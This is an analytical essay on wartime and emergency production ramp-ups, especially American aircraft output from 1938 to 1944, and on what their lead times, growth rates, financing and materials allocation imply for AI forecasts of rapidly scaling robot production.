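# Wartime and Emergency Production Ramp-Ups as Evidence on How Fast Industry Can Grow

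## What an emergency ramp-up is and why AI forecasters study it

An emergency ramp-up is a rise in the output of a physical product, such as bombers, cargo ships or vaccine doses, under a priority that overrides the normal limits on money and materials. A government usually grants that priority, typically because of a war or an epidemic. Manufacturers normally expand about as fast as their customers, bankers and suppliers allow, and they wait their turn for steel and machine tools. In an emergency, the state pays in advance, accepts that the plant may be useless in three years, and moves the product to the front of the queue.

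Defence analysts use the broader term mobilisation for turning a country's resources into military power. *What It Takes to Mobilize for War* (Harrison, 2026) counts a surge in weapons production as one part of it, alongside surges in spending and personnel. Historians and military planners have studied such production surges for decades, especially the American one of the Second World War. More recently, people who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence have begun studying them too, because they want to know how fast factories could turn out robots if AI became good enough to control them. Peacetime offers few precedents for the demand that such robots would create.

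### From the decision to full output

Two delays matter in any ramp-up, both measured from the decision to produce. Lead time ends with the first acceptable unit, and time to rate ends when output reaches its planned or peak rate. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, part of the official American history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, reports that a new aircraft assembly plant took on average eighteen months to produce its first acceptable plane and thirty-one months to reach full operation. Those averages count from the start of construction, so the delays from the decision were longer.

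A ramp-up needs money first, because somebody has to pay for the plant before there is anything to sell. The contract also has to settle who takes the loss if the emergency ends early, which can cause delays even when the funds exist. American aircraft makers refused contracts in the summer of 1940 until Congress changed the rules on profits and taxes. The government paid 89 per cent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945.

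A firm can then enlarge its existing factory, convert a plant or build a greenfield plant. Conversion means turning an existing plant, with its building, workforce or machines, to a new product, as when a distillery switches from gin to hand sanitiser. A greenfield plant is built from nothing on a new site. A supermarket built in a field outside town, for example, needs its own road, drains and power line before its shelves can be installed.

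Engineers cannot fit out either kind of plant until they know exactly what it will make. They therefore need a design freeze, the point after which the product no longer changes, so that tools and layout can stay fixed as well. Tooling comes next, and consists of the machines, the jigs that hold parts in position while workers join them, and the dies that press metal into shape. Most of the money goes on this step. About 61 per cent of the spending that the Army Air Forces oversaw went on machinery and equipment, and only 35 per cent on buildings. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, likewise treats the building as a smaller part of making a factory than the production line inside it, with its precision equipment, process and trained operators.

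A plant also needs people, and the scarce ones are often the managers and engineers who know how to run a large operation. The Army Air Forces history attributes the car industry's contribution to aircraft output chiefly to such people, and less to its machinery and buildings.

Supply is harder to see from outside. A product needs all its inputs in proportion, so output at any given moment is capped by the binding input, which is the material, machine, skill or component in shortest supply relative to need. A cook with flour for forty pancakes and eggs for ten can make only ten, and more flour won't help. If the cook buys more eggs, the milk may run out next. The binding input changes in the same way as a ramp-up proceeds. In the American aircraft programme, one early worry was the oleo strut, the shock absorber in a plane's landing gear. Two companies made practically all of them and held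 all the patents, and the authorities had to bring in Ford and several other outsiders to make more. Harrison sees the same pattern in whole countries, where economic strength, workforce, industrial capacity or political will can become the bottleneck.

Once a plant is built, equipped and supplied with parts, it still has to be commissioned, which means starting it, testing it and fixing faults until it produces as intended. This can take months, and much of what comes off the line during that time is scrap. Yield is the share of units made that pass inspection, so if 90 of every 100 units pass, the yield is 90 per cent. A new line with a low yield can run day and night and still ship very little.

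Output then climbs to the full rate as workers get quicker with practice and managers rearrange whatever slows them down. This stage is easy to underestimate. Four government bomber plants, at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha, had construction contracts by March 1941. In December 1942 General Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, told his staff that the plants were working at 20 per cent of capacity or less and were not expected to reach full operation until late 1943.

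These steps overlap, and emergency ramp-ups save much of their time by making them overlap more. In August 1940, for example, the War Department let manufacturers buy tools and materials for aircraft before the contracts were signed. Planners can go further and build the plant while the product or the process is still in development, a risky approach known as concurrency. Extra money is more effective at overlapping steps than at shortening a step that consists of finding out what is wrong.

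### The American mobilisation, 1938 to 1944

Britain and France began the American build-up. Between the spring of 1938 and the outbreak of war in September 1939 they ordered more than 1,500 planes from American makers, and much larger orders followed. According to the Army Air Forces history, the expansion they paid for brought the peak of American aircraft production forward by as much as a year. On 16 May 1940, with German armies advancing into France, President Franklin D. Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes, when the industry could make at most about 15,000 a year. None of the new combat-plane plants authorised after June 1940 had delivered an aircraft when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. Production in America's first year of war relied on older factories, which had been much enlarged. The government stopped the manufacture of passenger cars after January 1942, and by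 June the car industry had put about two-thirds of its machine tools on war work. Most of the new aircraft plants reached full operation in 1943. According to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*, output rose from 921 warplanes in 1939 to a peak of 96,318 in 1944. The factories could have made more that year, but the armed forces no longer needed as many planes and the government cut its aircraft programmes.

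### The claim that physical output could double every year

AI forecasters study this history because of the idea of an industrial explosion, in which physical output grows very fast once automated factories can build more automated factories. At present, a firm that buys more machines needs more people to work them, and industry can't produce workers the way it produces machines. If AI could control robots well enough to do the physical work of production, including making robots, that limit would disappear. Factories could then put most of their output into building more factories, and growth would compound.

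*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an institute that studies the consequences of advanced AI, estimates that robots directed by abundant AI could at first double in number in about a year or less, with physical technology no better than today's. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others, and similarly estimates that physical output would double roughly every year, where it now takes decades. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, also has a self-contained robot economy doubling in about a year, and faster while it can still trade with the human economy.

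Binder expects that once the right AI appears, the economy's overall production will still take several years to double for the first time, because the automated factories do not yet exist and the machine tools for building them are in short supply. Forethought calls its note rough, and one passage in its appendix gives an initial doubling time of a few years. Forethought also concedes that complex factories often take more than a year to build, although it thinks very ambitious ones can go up faster "when people are really trying".

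The historical record is evidence on that last point, since people were really trying in 1942. It bears most directly on the early build-out, when human workers and existing factories would still do most of the work. It is also relevant to the later, self-sustaining phase because it shows how long plants take to go from order to full output. During those months a plant adds nothing to the next round of growth, so the delay matters more the shorter the claimed doubling time. Binder's calculation allows for construction lags and still arrives at a doubling in well under two years. An aircraft assembly plant under wartime priority needed thirty-one months to reach full operation. AI might do much better than that, but someone who expects it to should be able to say which steps would get shorter.

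### One war, two readings

Forecasters who expect fast industrial growth often cite Willow Run, Ford's bomber plant in Michigan. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, says the plant was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government's request. Alexander credits near-unlimited money and government support, capable people in charge, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories. The argument is that a superintelligent AI would probably have all of these, so it might do in one year what officials in the 1940s did in three. Alexander is sceptical of this last step. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* also cites the wartime switch by car companies to planes and tanks "in a matter of years", and estimates that converted car factories could make a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five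 years. Todd adds that it could take much longer if car factories prove unsuitable.

The other reading, that ramp-ups take years, comes mostly from people who worry about weapons. Hacker (2025), in *How the Arsenal of Democracy Can Get Back On Its Feet*, is concerned with American readiness for a long war against China and does not discuss superintelligence. Hacker writes that planners between the world wars expected mobilisation to take eighteen months, but many items took two to three years to reach full production, even after the government had dropped competitive bidding and waived regulations to get plants built. Mobilisation was "measured in years, not months". Sceptics about AI make a similar case from other evidence. In Cotra and Lee's published debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee estimates that going from a working prototype of a fully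 capable humanoid robot to a hundred million or a billion of them would take ten to twenty years. He is thinking of delivery robots and self-driving cars, which spread far more slowly than their early demonstrations suggested. Neither had a government at war behind it, so the wartime record is a harder test of his view. The new plants that were empty in December 1941 are probably the best support he could find in that record.

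The two readings rest on mostly the same facts. Three years is very fast for an industry that had been building aircraft largely by hand, but slow compared with a claim of doubling every year. How fast the programme looks also depends on the starting date chosen. The 1944 peak came about two years after Pearl Harbor, four after Roosevelt's call and six after the first foreign orders.

Another problem with the analogy, which counts against optimistic forecasts, is that much wartime growth was reallocation, in which one product grew by taking resources from others. Bomber production multiplied partly because Detroit had stopped making cars. An industrial explosion would have to raise total output, and production records for planes or tanks alone cannot show how fast that can happen. On the other hand, demand for a robot that could replace a manual worker might exceed anything a war ministry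 ever ordered. Denain and Rivière, who use wartime ramp-ups as a reference class (a set of past cases used to forecast a new one), weigh that larger incentive against a wartime government's power to redirect whole industries. They leave open whether the comparison overstates or understates how fast robot production could grow.

Much of the answer lies in the separate steps, and some episodes show a particular step far better than others do.

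| Step | Episode that shows it best |
|---|---|
| Funding the plant and securing materials | American aircraft and munitions orders from 1938, which paid for factories before the country was at war |
| Choosing the plant | The American car industry's turn to war production in 1942 |
| Freezing the design and tooling up | Willow Run, Ford's plant for the B-24 bomber |
| Starting the process | Hanford and Oak Ridge, where the atomic bomb project put up plants before engineers had made the processes work |
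| Holding quality | The radio proximity fuze, a tiny radio set that detonates a shell as it nears its target |
| Raising the rate through repetition | The Liberty shipyards, which built one standard cargo ship again and again |
| Raising the rate by adding production lines | The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021 |
| Clearing the slowest input | Artillery shells and drones since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 |

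## Measuring how fast a ramp-up went

Between 1940 and 1944, American output of heavy bombers doubled every six months, the total weight of airframes produced (body, wings and tail) every nine months, and the number of military planes of all kinds every twelve. The measured speed of a ramp-up can change a good deal with the choice of unit, starting date or span of years.

### When the clock starts

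Lead time and time to rate must be counted from a single decision, but a large programme seldom has one. The Air Corps, the army's air arm at the time, launched a plan for 5,500 planes in the spring of 1939. According to *Production Planning and Organization*, in The Army Air Forces in World War II, that plan guided the Air Corps's expansion for more than a year. British and French orders were already a year old when the plan was launched.

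The US aircraft ramp-up is usually timed from Roosevelt's call for 50,000 planes in May 1940, but its length still depends on the endpoint. An output of 50,000 a year is about 4,170 a month. The monthly tables in *Aircraft and Equipment*, part of the Army Air Forces' wartime statistics, show production first passing that level in August 1942, after 27 months. Production peaked at 9,086 military planes a month in March 1944, after 46 months.

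The choice of start date matters even more for a single model. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official Army Air Forces history, lists the time from the start of design to the 500th finished plane for twelve combat aircraft. The B-17 bomber took seven and three-quarter years, from August 1934 to April 1942. But the Air Corps signed no contract for more than 25 B-17s until June 1940, and the 500th was finished 22 months later. Most of the longer figure reflects low government demand for the plane.

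The five models whose design began after 1938 are a fairer test. Their first production planes appeared 15 to 37 months after design started, and the 500th followed 9 to 17 months after the first. So most of the difference between a quick programme, such as the P-51 fighter, and a slow one, such as the B-29 bomber, arose before the first production plane.

### What to count

A plain count of aircraft treats a two-seat trainer and a four-engine bomber as equal. Levenson (1944), in *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry*, a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, argued for measuring output by weight instead. American factories moved from light planes to heavy ones as the war went on and also made large quantities of spare parts, so a plain count understates their growth. It overstates growth in Germany, where factories turned to small fighters as the war went against them. They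 made 56 per cent more planes in 1944 than in 1943, but only 23 per cent more airframe by weight.

Measuring output by weight has its own bias, because heavier planes take less labour per pound. In January 1944 a B-24 bomber took 14,500 hours of labour at the San Diego plant and a P-38 fighter took 9,600 hours at Burbank, but the average bomber that year weighed nearly three times as much as the average fighter. A shift towards bombers therefore raises total weight faster than it raises the work done.

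The dollar value of output includes engines and instruments as well as airframes, but it depends on prices, and the price of a B-17 fell by about a third between the early orders and 1944. The usual estimate of thirtyfold growth in value also mixes two price bases. The Aircraft Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures, 1945* (1945) values 1944 output at a fixed wartime cost per unit and 1940 output at 1940 costs. Since planes were getting cheaper, thirtyfold is probably too low.

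### The formulas, applied to American aircraft

The annual multiplier for a single year is that year's output divided by the previous year's. Over several years, the average multiplier is

m = (Q_end / Q_start)^(1/n)

where Q is annual output and n is the number of years between the two totals. From 1940 to 1944 n is four, although the period includes five calendar years. The doubling time in months is

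T = 12 × ln 2 / ln m

where ln is the natural logarithm. A multiplier of 2 gives a doubling time of 12 months, a multiplier of 4 gives 6 months, and a multiplier of 1.5 gives about 20.

Airframe weight, including spare parts, rose from 24.6 million pounds in 1940 to 1,101 million in 1944. The ratio is 44.8, and its fourth root gives an annual multiplier of 2.59 and a doubling time of 8.75 months. Military plane production rose from 6,028 to 96,318 over the same period, a ratio of 16, which gives an annual multiplier of 2.0 and a doubling time of 12 months. The official history prints the 1940 total as both 6,028 and 6,086, but the difference doesn't affect these rounded results. The table gives the same calculations for the other measures in *The Production Record*.

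| Measure, 1940 to 1944 | Growth | Annual multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 263-fold | 4.0 | 6 months |
| Airframe weight | 45-fold | 2.6 | 9 months |
| Value | 30-fold | 2.3 | 10 months |
| Total engine horsepower | 27-fold | 2.3 | 10 months |
| Military planes | 16-fold | 2.0 | 12 months |
| Workers | about 16-fold | 2.0 | 12 months |
| Floor space | about 12-fold | 1.9 | 13 months |

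Output grew 45-fold by weight but 16-fold by count because the mix shifted toward heavier planes. Trainers fell from 45 per cent of military planes in 1940 to 8 per cent in 1944, while four-engine bombers rose from 1 per cent to 17 per cent. The average weight per plane, including its share of spares, rose from about 4,100 pounds to 11,400, a factor of 2.8.

The workforce grew 16-fold while the weight produced grew 45-fold, so each worker's yearly output nearly tripled. Output per square foot nearly quadrupled. The official history credits new production techniques more than any other factor. Its figures for labour and floor space are estimates, because nobody kept full records of the subcontractors. Still, the floor-space row is the right one to compare with a claim that factories will double every year, because it measures the factories themselves. Floor space took a little over a year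 to double, even with wartime priority and the government paying for most of the plant.

An average also hides changes in the growth rate. The number of planes produced grew by a factor of 3.2 in 1941, 2.5 in 1942, 1.8 in 1943 and 1.1 in 1944. Their total weight grew by factors of 3.7, 3.5, 2.4 and 1.5 in the same years. Only in 1943 did either measure grow at close to its average rate.

If the product was already growing before the emergency, the multiplier alone overstates the emergency's effect. Denain and Rivière therefore compare the multipliers before and after each shock. American fighter production was growing by a factor of 1.25 a year before the wartime shock and 2.8 a year after it, so the shock a little more than doubled the annual multiplier.

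### The head start from Allied orders

The doubling time depends on the starting year, even when the unit stays the same. The Aircraft Industries Association put military output at 1,800 planes in 1938 and 2,141 in 1939. The doubling time up to 1944 is 12.5 months measured from 1938, 11 from 1939, 12 from 1940 and nearly 16 from 1941. Smithsonian magazine gives 921 warplanes for 1939, presumably for a narrower category, which would shorten the doubling time from that year to 9 months.

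The more serious problem is that any start date in 1940 leaves out the expansion Britain and France had already paid for. Floor space in American airframe, engine and propeller plants grew from 9.5 million square feet at the beginning of 1939 to 13.1 million a year later, and to 25.5 million at the beginning of 1941. By February 1941 the two governments had committed $123 million to extending American plants and speeding up their production. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, their orders had roughly quadrupled the country's capacity to make aircraft engines, mostly before the American programme of June 1940 began. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, said that without the Allied orders the country would have had "only a small fraction" of its existing plants.

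The official history estimates that all this saved "perhaps" as much as a year, a judgement not based on any calculation. If it is right, the climb from Roosevelt's call to the peak, which took 46 months, would otherwise have taken up to 58. A country whose industry resembled America's in 1938, with no foreign customers to enlarge it first, should probably expect the same climb to take closer to five years than four.

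### How the figures mislead

American heavy bomber production shows how a tiny starting base inflates growth rates. Factories delivered 61 heavy bombers in 1940, 313 in 1941, 2,576 in 1942, 9,485 in 1943 and 16,045 in 1944. The yearly multiplier peaked at 8.2 in 1942, but output rose by about 2,300 planes that year, compared with more than 6,500 in 1944, when the multiplier was 1.7. Very high early multipliers that fall as the yearly additions grow are a sign of this effect. The doubling time through 1944 is six months if measured from 1940, but nine months if measured from 1942, when heavy bombers were in real production.

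A more extreme case is American aircraft output in the First World War, which rose from 411 in 1916 to 14,020 in 1918, a doubling time of under five months. The Aircraft Industries Association warned, however, that its early figures were good only for showing trends. Denain and Rivière are similarly cautious about humanoid robot output, which they estimate at about 16,000 in 2025 and doubling every six months. They call that base "tiny, anomalous" and put more trust in the growth of four-legged robots, which sell in larger numbers.

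Putting idle capacity to use produces growth that can happen only once. Before the war, most American aircraft plants worked little more than one shift a day, and they made fewer than 4,000 planes in 1938. After war began in Europe, the Air Corps estimated that the existing plants could make 15,000 military planes a year. According to the official history, this estimate was too high because military planes are heavier than civilian ones. But even half that number would have been roughly double the 1938 output, with no new buildings.

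When a ramp-up draws on idle capacity, output rises faster than floor space and people work longer hours. The average working week in airframe plants went from 41 hours in January 1940 to 49 in January 1942, and Levenson attributed part of the 1941 rise in output per worker to longer hours. After 1942 output per hour also rose, which extra shifts can't explain.

Output can also stop growing because the buyer has enough. The multiplier for 1944 was only 1.1, but the government was cutting its orders, and employment figures suggest that the industry had not reached its limit. Between January and August 1944 the number of people making airframes fell by about a sixth, while the weight each produced in a month rose from 78 pounds to 96. A shortage of parts or metal would normally have reduced output per worker. Measured only to 1943, the doubling time is just over 9 months for planes and 7 months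 for weight, which is a better guide to what the industry could do. Some of the slowdown during 1943 did reflect a limit on production, though, because shortages of aluminium held it up until that summer.

Production targets that are repeated often enough come to be treated as results. In a retrospective on Roosevelt's 1940 call for 50,000 planes, the Aerospace Industries Association (the trade body's later name) said that industry had more than met the demands on it. Industry did exceed that target, but it missed the higher ones he set in January 1942. It delivered 47,836 planes in 1942 against a target of 60,000, and 85,898 in 1943 against 125,000.

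Annual rates can also overstate output. *The Production Record* gives a peak rate of almost 110,000 planes a year for March 1944, but this is one month's output multiplied by twelve. Deliveries in the twelve months from September 1943 to August 1944 were 101,409. Round numbers and words like "capacity", "programme" and "on order" can mislead too, so it is safer to use a count of units that a customer accepted.

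The last trap is that people mostly remember the successful ramp-ups, a bias that is hard to see by studying any one of them. Forecasters cite Willow Run, which delivered 6,792 bombers, but not the Higgins plant in New Orleans, which cost the government more than $23 million and delivered two transport planes before the war ended. *Aircraft and Equipment* lists the output of every American plant, and many delivered few aircraft. Three factories made the AT-21, a trainer for bomber crews, and delivered 174 between them.

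A low plane count doesn't always mean a plant failed. The Fisher Body plant in Cleveland built only 14 planes, but it also made parts for the B-29. But the official average of thirty-one months for a new assembly plant to reach full operation presumably leaves out the plants that never reached it, because they have no date to average. A list in which every case succeeded is a sign of selection, and all six cases in Denain and Rivière's main table grew faster after the shock than before it.

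The measured growth rate also depends on which country is chosen. From 1940 to 1944, Japan's output of military aircraft doubled about every 19 months and Germany's about every 26, while Britain's did not quite double over the four years. The British rate understates what Britain achieved, since it had nearly doubled its output in 1940 alone and later moved to heavier planes. Still, all three governments badly wanted aircraft, and none came near the American doubling time of 12 months. The United States had started from lower output than Britain or Germany, and no enemy was bombing its factories.

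## Paying for capacity early and deciding who gets materials

The British and French buyers whose orders gave American industry its head start took a risk by paying for factories before they knew how many planes they would need. Washington faced the same risk in 1940, when Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes without saying which kinds. William Knudsen, the former General Motors president who took charge of production, kept asking the armed forces, "How many pieces do you want?" According to The Army Air Forces in World War II, General Arnold gave Knudsen a list by type on 5 June, and the army went on changing it for years. If the government had waited for a settled list before building factories, it would have lost the months needed to build them.

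General Marshall, the army's chief of staff, thought the army should buy capacity, since planes built long before the country entered the war would be obsolete by the time the army used them. Arnold wanted the industry to keep working at full speed even if the army ended up with too many planes. He suggested ordering another 15,000 for the year starting in July 1942 and selling, giving away or melting down the surplus.

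The War Department had also tried a cheaper way to prepare, using educational orders, which were small contracts that let a firm practise making an unfamiliar weapon. The department had asked for them since 1927, but Congress approved them only in 1938 and provided $34.5 million for fiscal years 1939 to 1941. The Air Corps got none of this money before 1940, partly because aircraft makers did not want the army to train car companies as future rivals.

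### Why the money sat unspent in 1940

In the summer of 1940 the government had money for planes but could not get firms to take it. Seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for 33. It had ordered only 343 combat aircraft in the hundred days to 20 August, roughly the time since Roosevelt's call.

Manufacturers objected that on 28 June Congress had cut the permitted profit on aircraft contracts from 12 per cent of cost to 8. Firms that had never mass-produced these planes could not estimate their costs, and they expected wages and material prices to rise. Manufacturers also said that under existing tax rules they would need sixteen to twenty years to write off a new plant, although the emergency might be over in two.

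Generous loans didn't solve the problem. In June Knudsen asked the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a government bank, to lend the aircraft company Curtiss-Wright the full cost of an engine plant near Cincinnati. According to American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories* (2026), the company would pay 3 per cent interest, repay the loan only out of the price of engines sold to the army and navy, and own the plant afterwards. Curtiss-Wright turned the offer down. Aircraft firms feared that military orders would stop long before a new plant had paid for itself, and the repayments, at $800 an engine, would have increased Curtiss-Wright's recorded profit, which the law now capped.

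### Taking the risk off the manufacturer

Clifford Durr, the RFC's general counsel, thought the government should own the plants it paid for. The RFC set up the Defense Plant Corporation on that principle in August 1940. A military service would propose a plant and a firm to run it. The Corporation paid for the building and machines, kept the title, and leased the plant to the firm. The firm hired the workers, managed production, and could buy the plant after the war. It no longer had to raise capital or worry about what a bomber factory would be worth in peacetime, though it still bore the ordinary risks of running one.

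The Corporation often released funds within a day of a request. By 1945 it had financed more than 2,300 facilities at a cost of about $9 billion and owned between 10 and 12 per cent of the country's industrial capacity. Working this fast left gaps in its accounts, and auditors complained after the war that it had never worked out how much it had invested in each plant.

Most of this money was authorised after 1941. *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation* (Henderson 1946) puts the RFC's wartime authorisations at $2.1 billion by the end of 1941 and another $4.2 billion in the first half of 1942, out of an eventual $9.8 billion. The Defense Plant Corporation accounted for more than nine-tenths of the total. If a new assembly plant begun in February 1942 had taken the average thirty-one months to reach full operation, it would have done so in September 1944, six months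 after aircraft output peaked. A dollar committed before Pearl Harbor therefore probably added more to peak output, on average, than one committed afterwards.

Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts let firms sign before they knew their costs. The government reimbursed those costs and paid a fee agreed in advance. A firm that expected a bomber to cost $300,000 and agreed to a $15,000 fee would still make $15,000 if the plane cost $400,000, so it would have little reason to keep costs down. Nearly every wartime aircraft contract took this form.

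The five-year tax write-off was for firms willing to build with their own money. Under the old rules, the owner of a $10 million building could deduct 5 per cent of its cost, or $500,000, from taxable income each year. If the orders stopped after five years, $7.5 million would remain to be deducted, perhaps with no income to deduct it from. At 20 per cent a year, the owner would have deducted the full cost by then. The scheme passed the Senate Finance Committee by 11 votes to 10, according to Alan Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*. Congress enacted it in October 1940, along with an excess-profits tax that replaced the fixed profit limit. The write-off eventually covered about $6.5 billion of facilities, but the War Department's certificates averaged less than $300,000 each. The deduction reduced a firm's loss but did not remove it, so firms facing a very large plant usually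 preferred the lease.

Gropman contrasts this building programme with Germany's approach of giving existing plants more materials and getting more weapons from them. This difference probably explains part of the gap between German and American growth in aircraft output, along with Germany's higher starting level and the Allied bombing.

### Why priority ratings stopped working

Once firms had contracts, they competed for the same metal. On 22 March 1941 the Office of Production Management, the civilian agency then responsible for war output, ordered aluminium producers to serve defence customers first. Over the following months it brought copper, steel, rubber and other materials under similar rules.

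According to *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996), the government's priority ratings for orders ran from A to C, with ten numbered bands in each letter. A supplier had to fill an A-1 order before an A-2. An official who rated a contract below A-1 risked the blame if it ran late, so officials gave A-1 freely. Prime contractors could pass ratings on to their subcontractors, and they also did so freely. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and it later added higher ratings, up to AAA.

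Adding new grades could not help for long, because a rating only gives an order a place in a queue. Suppose a mill can supply 100 tonnes of copper a month and has orders for 150, all rated A-1. The mill can't use the ratings to choose between orders, and the 50 tonnes it can't deliver may include the piece needed to finish a ship. Even a perfect ranking would not have shown the army that its programme needed more copper than the country had.

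Shortages also encouraged firms and supply officers to order early and order too much. *Full Tide of War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's 1946 history of the wartime government, describes shipyards holding steel they could not use for eighteen months while the navy urgently needed escort ships to fight submarines. In the summer and autumn of 1942, scores and possibly hundreds of production lines closed briefly because materials had stopped arriving.

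Other countries had the same trouble. Peter Layton, in the Australian defence publication The Forge (2026), compares Australia, Canada and the United States and finds that none devised a priority system that lasted. He argues that the scarcer the manufacturing resources, the sooner such a system collapses. This matters for forecasts in which robots get first claim on everything, because top priority can greatly speed up a product that uses a small share of the country's copper but does much less for a programme that needs most of it.

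### The feasibility dispute

In January 1942 the War Production Board, which had just replaced the Office of Production Management, added up what the armed forces and other agencies wanted that year. The incomplete list came to about $60 billion, but the Board estimated that the economy could produce only about $40 billion.

Two of the Board's economists, Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan, made most of the case against the military's figures. Edelstein's *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) describes their method as an analysis of national product and the labour force. They estimated how much the whole economy could make with the workers it had and compared that with the total of the orders. No single supply officer could have made this comparison, because each saw only one programme.

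People usually defended very high targets by saying that they spurred everyone on. The Board accepted this up to a point but argued that impossible targets reduced useful output. Manufacturers ran ahead of schedule on the easy items and fell behind on the hard ones, and the army could not use a tank without treads. Excessive targets also seemed to justify building more factories, which used up steel that existing factories needed.

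On 6 October 1942 Nathan told the Board that the 1943 programmes totalled $115 billion and could not be met. According to HistoryNet, the two sides fought for two weeks over the economists' report, which infuriated General Brehon Somervell, the head of army supply. The military then conceded that its targets should not be far above the estimated maximum.

The army halved its 1942 programme between February and November. The programme was $62 billion in February, $45 billion in April, $38 billion in May, $40 billion in September and $31 billion on 12 November, which was roughly what the army received. Total war production in 1942 exceeded the economists' estimated maximum by about 10 per cent, so they had been somewhat too cautious, but the services' error was several times larger.

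### Allotting steel, copper and aluminium

The Board had already tried to replace ratings with the Production Requirements Plan. Under the plan, each large contractor reported its needs and stocks, and the Board decided how much of each material the contractor could buy. The Board lacked the staff to do this for some 10,000 firms, and the army disliked the plan.

Soon after a Board committee recommended the British method of allocating steel, Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the Board in September 1942, brought the rival camps together with advisers from Britain. The resulting Controlled Materials Plan was announced on 2 November 1942, and began partial operation on 1 April 1943 and full operation on 1 July. It rationed only steel, copper and aluminium.

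Each claimant agency, such as the War Department or the Maritime Commission, told the Board how much of the three metals it needed in the coming quarter. The Board compared the requests with expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. Each agency cut its programme to fit, then divided its metal among its main contractors, who passed shares down to their subcontractors. Every share carried an allotment number, and mills rolled metal only for orders that had one. Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The plan began with seven claimants, and by August 1943 the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) listed fourteen.

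The plan had to allocate only three metals because almost every weapon needed at least one of them. An agency that received less steel had to order fewer tanks, so it also needed fewer engines, tyres and workers. Landon-Lane and Rockoff give figures for how the plan worked in the last quarter of 1943.

| Fourth quarter of 1943 | Agencies asked for | Estimated supply | Board allotted | Agencies passed on to contractors |
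|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

The agencies still asked for more material than there was, but they passed on only 88 per cent of the available aluminium and 96 per cent of the copper, so the worst shortages were over.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff found from monthly figures that munitions output had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. Many historians have credited the plan with the success of the whole mobilisation, because output rose from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff's statistical tests show growth speeding up in January 1942 and slowing in late 1943 or 1944, with no general acceleration in between. Of the main weapon categories, only ammunition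 sped up during that interval, in February 1943. They conclude that factories simply took time to build, and that government money and the prospect of profit had drawn firms in much as gold drew people to California in 1849.

Their argument about the plan's starting date is convincing. It is less conclusive about the cuts in military programmes, which came months earlier and may have prevented a slowdown that would otherwise have appeared in the data. Even so, anyone who thinks better allocation made American output grow much faster has to explain why the growth rate didn't rise.

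### How the binding input moved

Once money was available, the first widespread shortage was of machine tools, the lathes, grinders and milling machines that shape metal parts. Their makers were small firms that remembered the army cancelling its orders after the First World War. A tool could take six months or more to build, and some makers already had eighteen months of orders waiting.

The Defense Plant Corporation broke the deadlock by promising to buy standard tools before any factory had asked for them, and by paying 30 per cent in advance. Governments later removed a similar risk by buying COVID-19 vaccines in advance. When a manufacturer bought a tool, the Corporation no longer had to take it. Henderson reports that the tool orders came to about $1.9 billion, yet the RFC's net investment in tools that it had to take was less than $3 million. Few parts of the mobilisation gained so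 much speed for so little money, but the method depended on manufacturers buying the tools.

According to Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools*, published in early 1942, annual machine tool deliveries rose from $200 million in 1939 to $840 million in 1941, while employment grew from 43,000 to 110,000. Deliveries had reached $100 million a month by Pearl Harbor, and the government then asked for $166 million a month. The Wairarapa Times-Age's *Machine Tools* (1942) reported a War Production Board announcement in December 1942 that output was fifteen times the 1939 level. But the Board also said that just over $1 billion of unfilled orders represented nine months' work, which implies a little over $110 million a month, or about seven times the 1939 rate. The lower multiple looks more believable.

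Tool orders affected the front line only after a long delay. Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?* pointed out that most weapons in use in 1942 came from plants that opened in 1941 with tools ordered in late 1940. By mid-1943 the aircraft programme had a substantial surplus of tools.

By then the main shortage had moved to materials, and aluminium is an example of why that shortage had not eased sooner. Each pound of aluminium took two pounds of alumina, which took about four pounds of high-grade bauxite ore, so smelters needed enough mines and refineries to supply them. Alcoa, the only American producer of raw aluminium, had assured officials in 1940 that it had enough capacity. But the Office of Production Management did its own calculation and found the aircraft programme at least 600 million pounds short.

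Defense Plant Corporation staff had a deal ready in mid-1941 with a new entrant, Reynolds Metals, when Jesse Jones, the head of the RFC, took over and negotiated personally with Alcoa. According to American Affairs, the delay is why less than a tenth of the planned new aluminium capacity was available when Pearl Harbor was attacked. Capacity grew nearly eightfold in four years, to 1.84 billion pounds in 1943. Copper output peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel in March 1944, and all three then declined because orders fell.

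Some parts remained scarce even where metal was plentiful. Shipyards could have all the steel they needed for a quarter but too few valves or motors, because the Controlled Materials Plan did not allocate these parts. From February 1943 the War Production Board therefore controlled delivery schedules for the scarcest components. It later tried to trace every component through each layer of subcontractors to the finished weapon, but the paperwork was unmanageable, and the Board simplified the system in February 1944.

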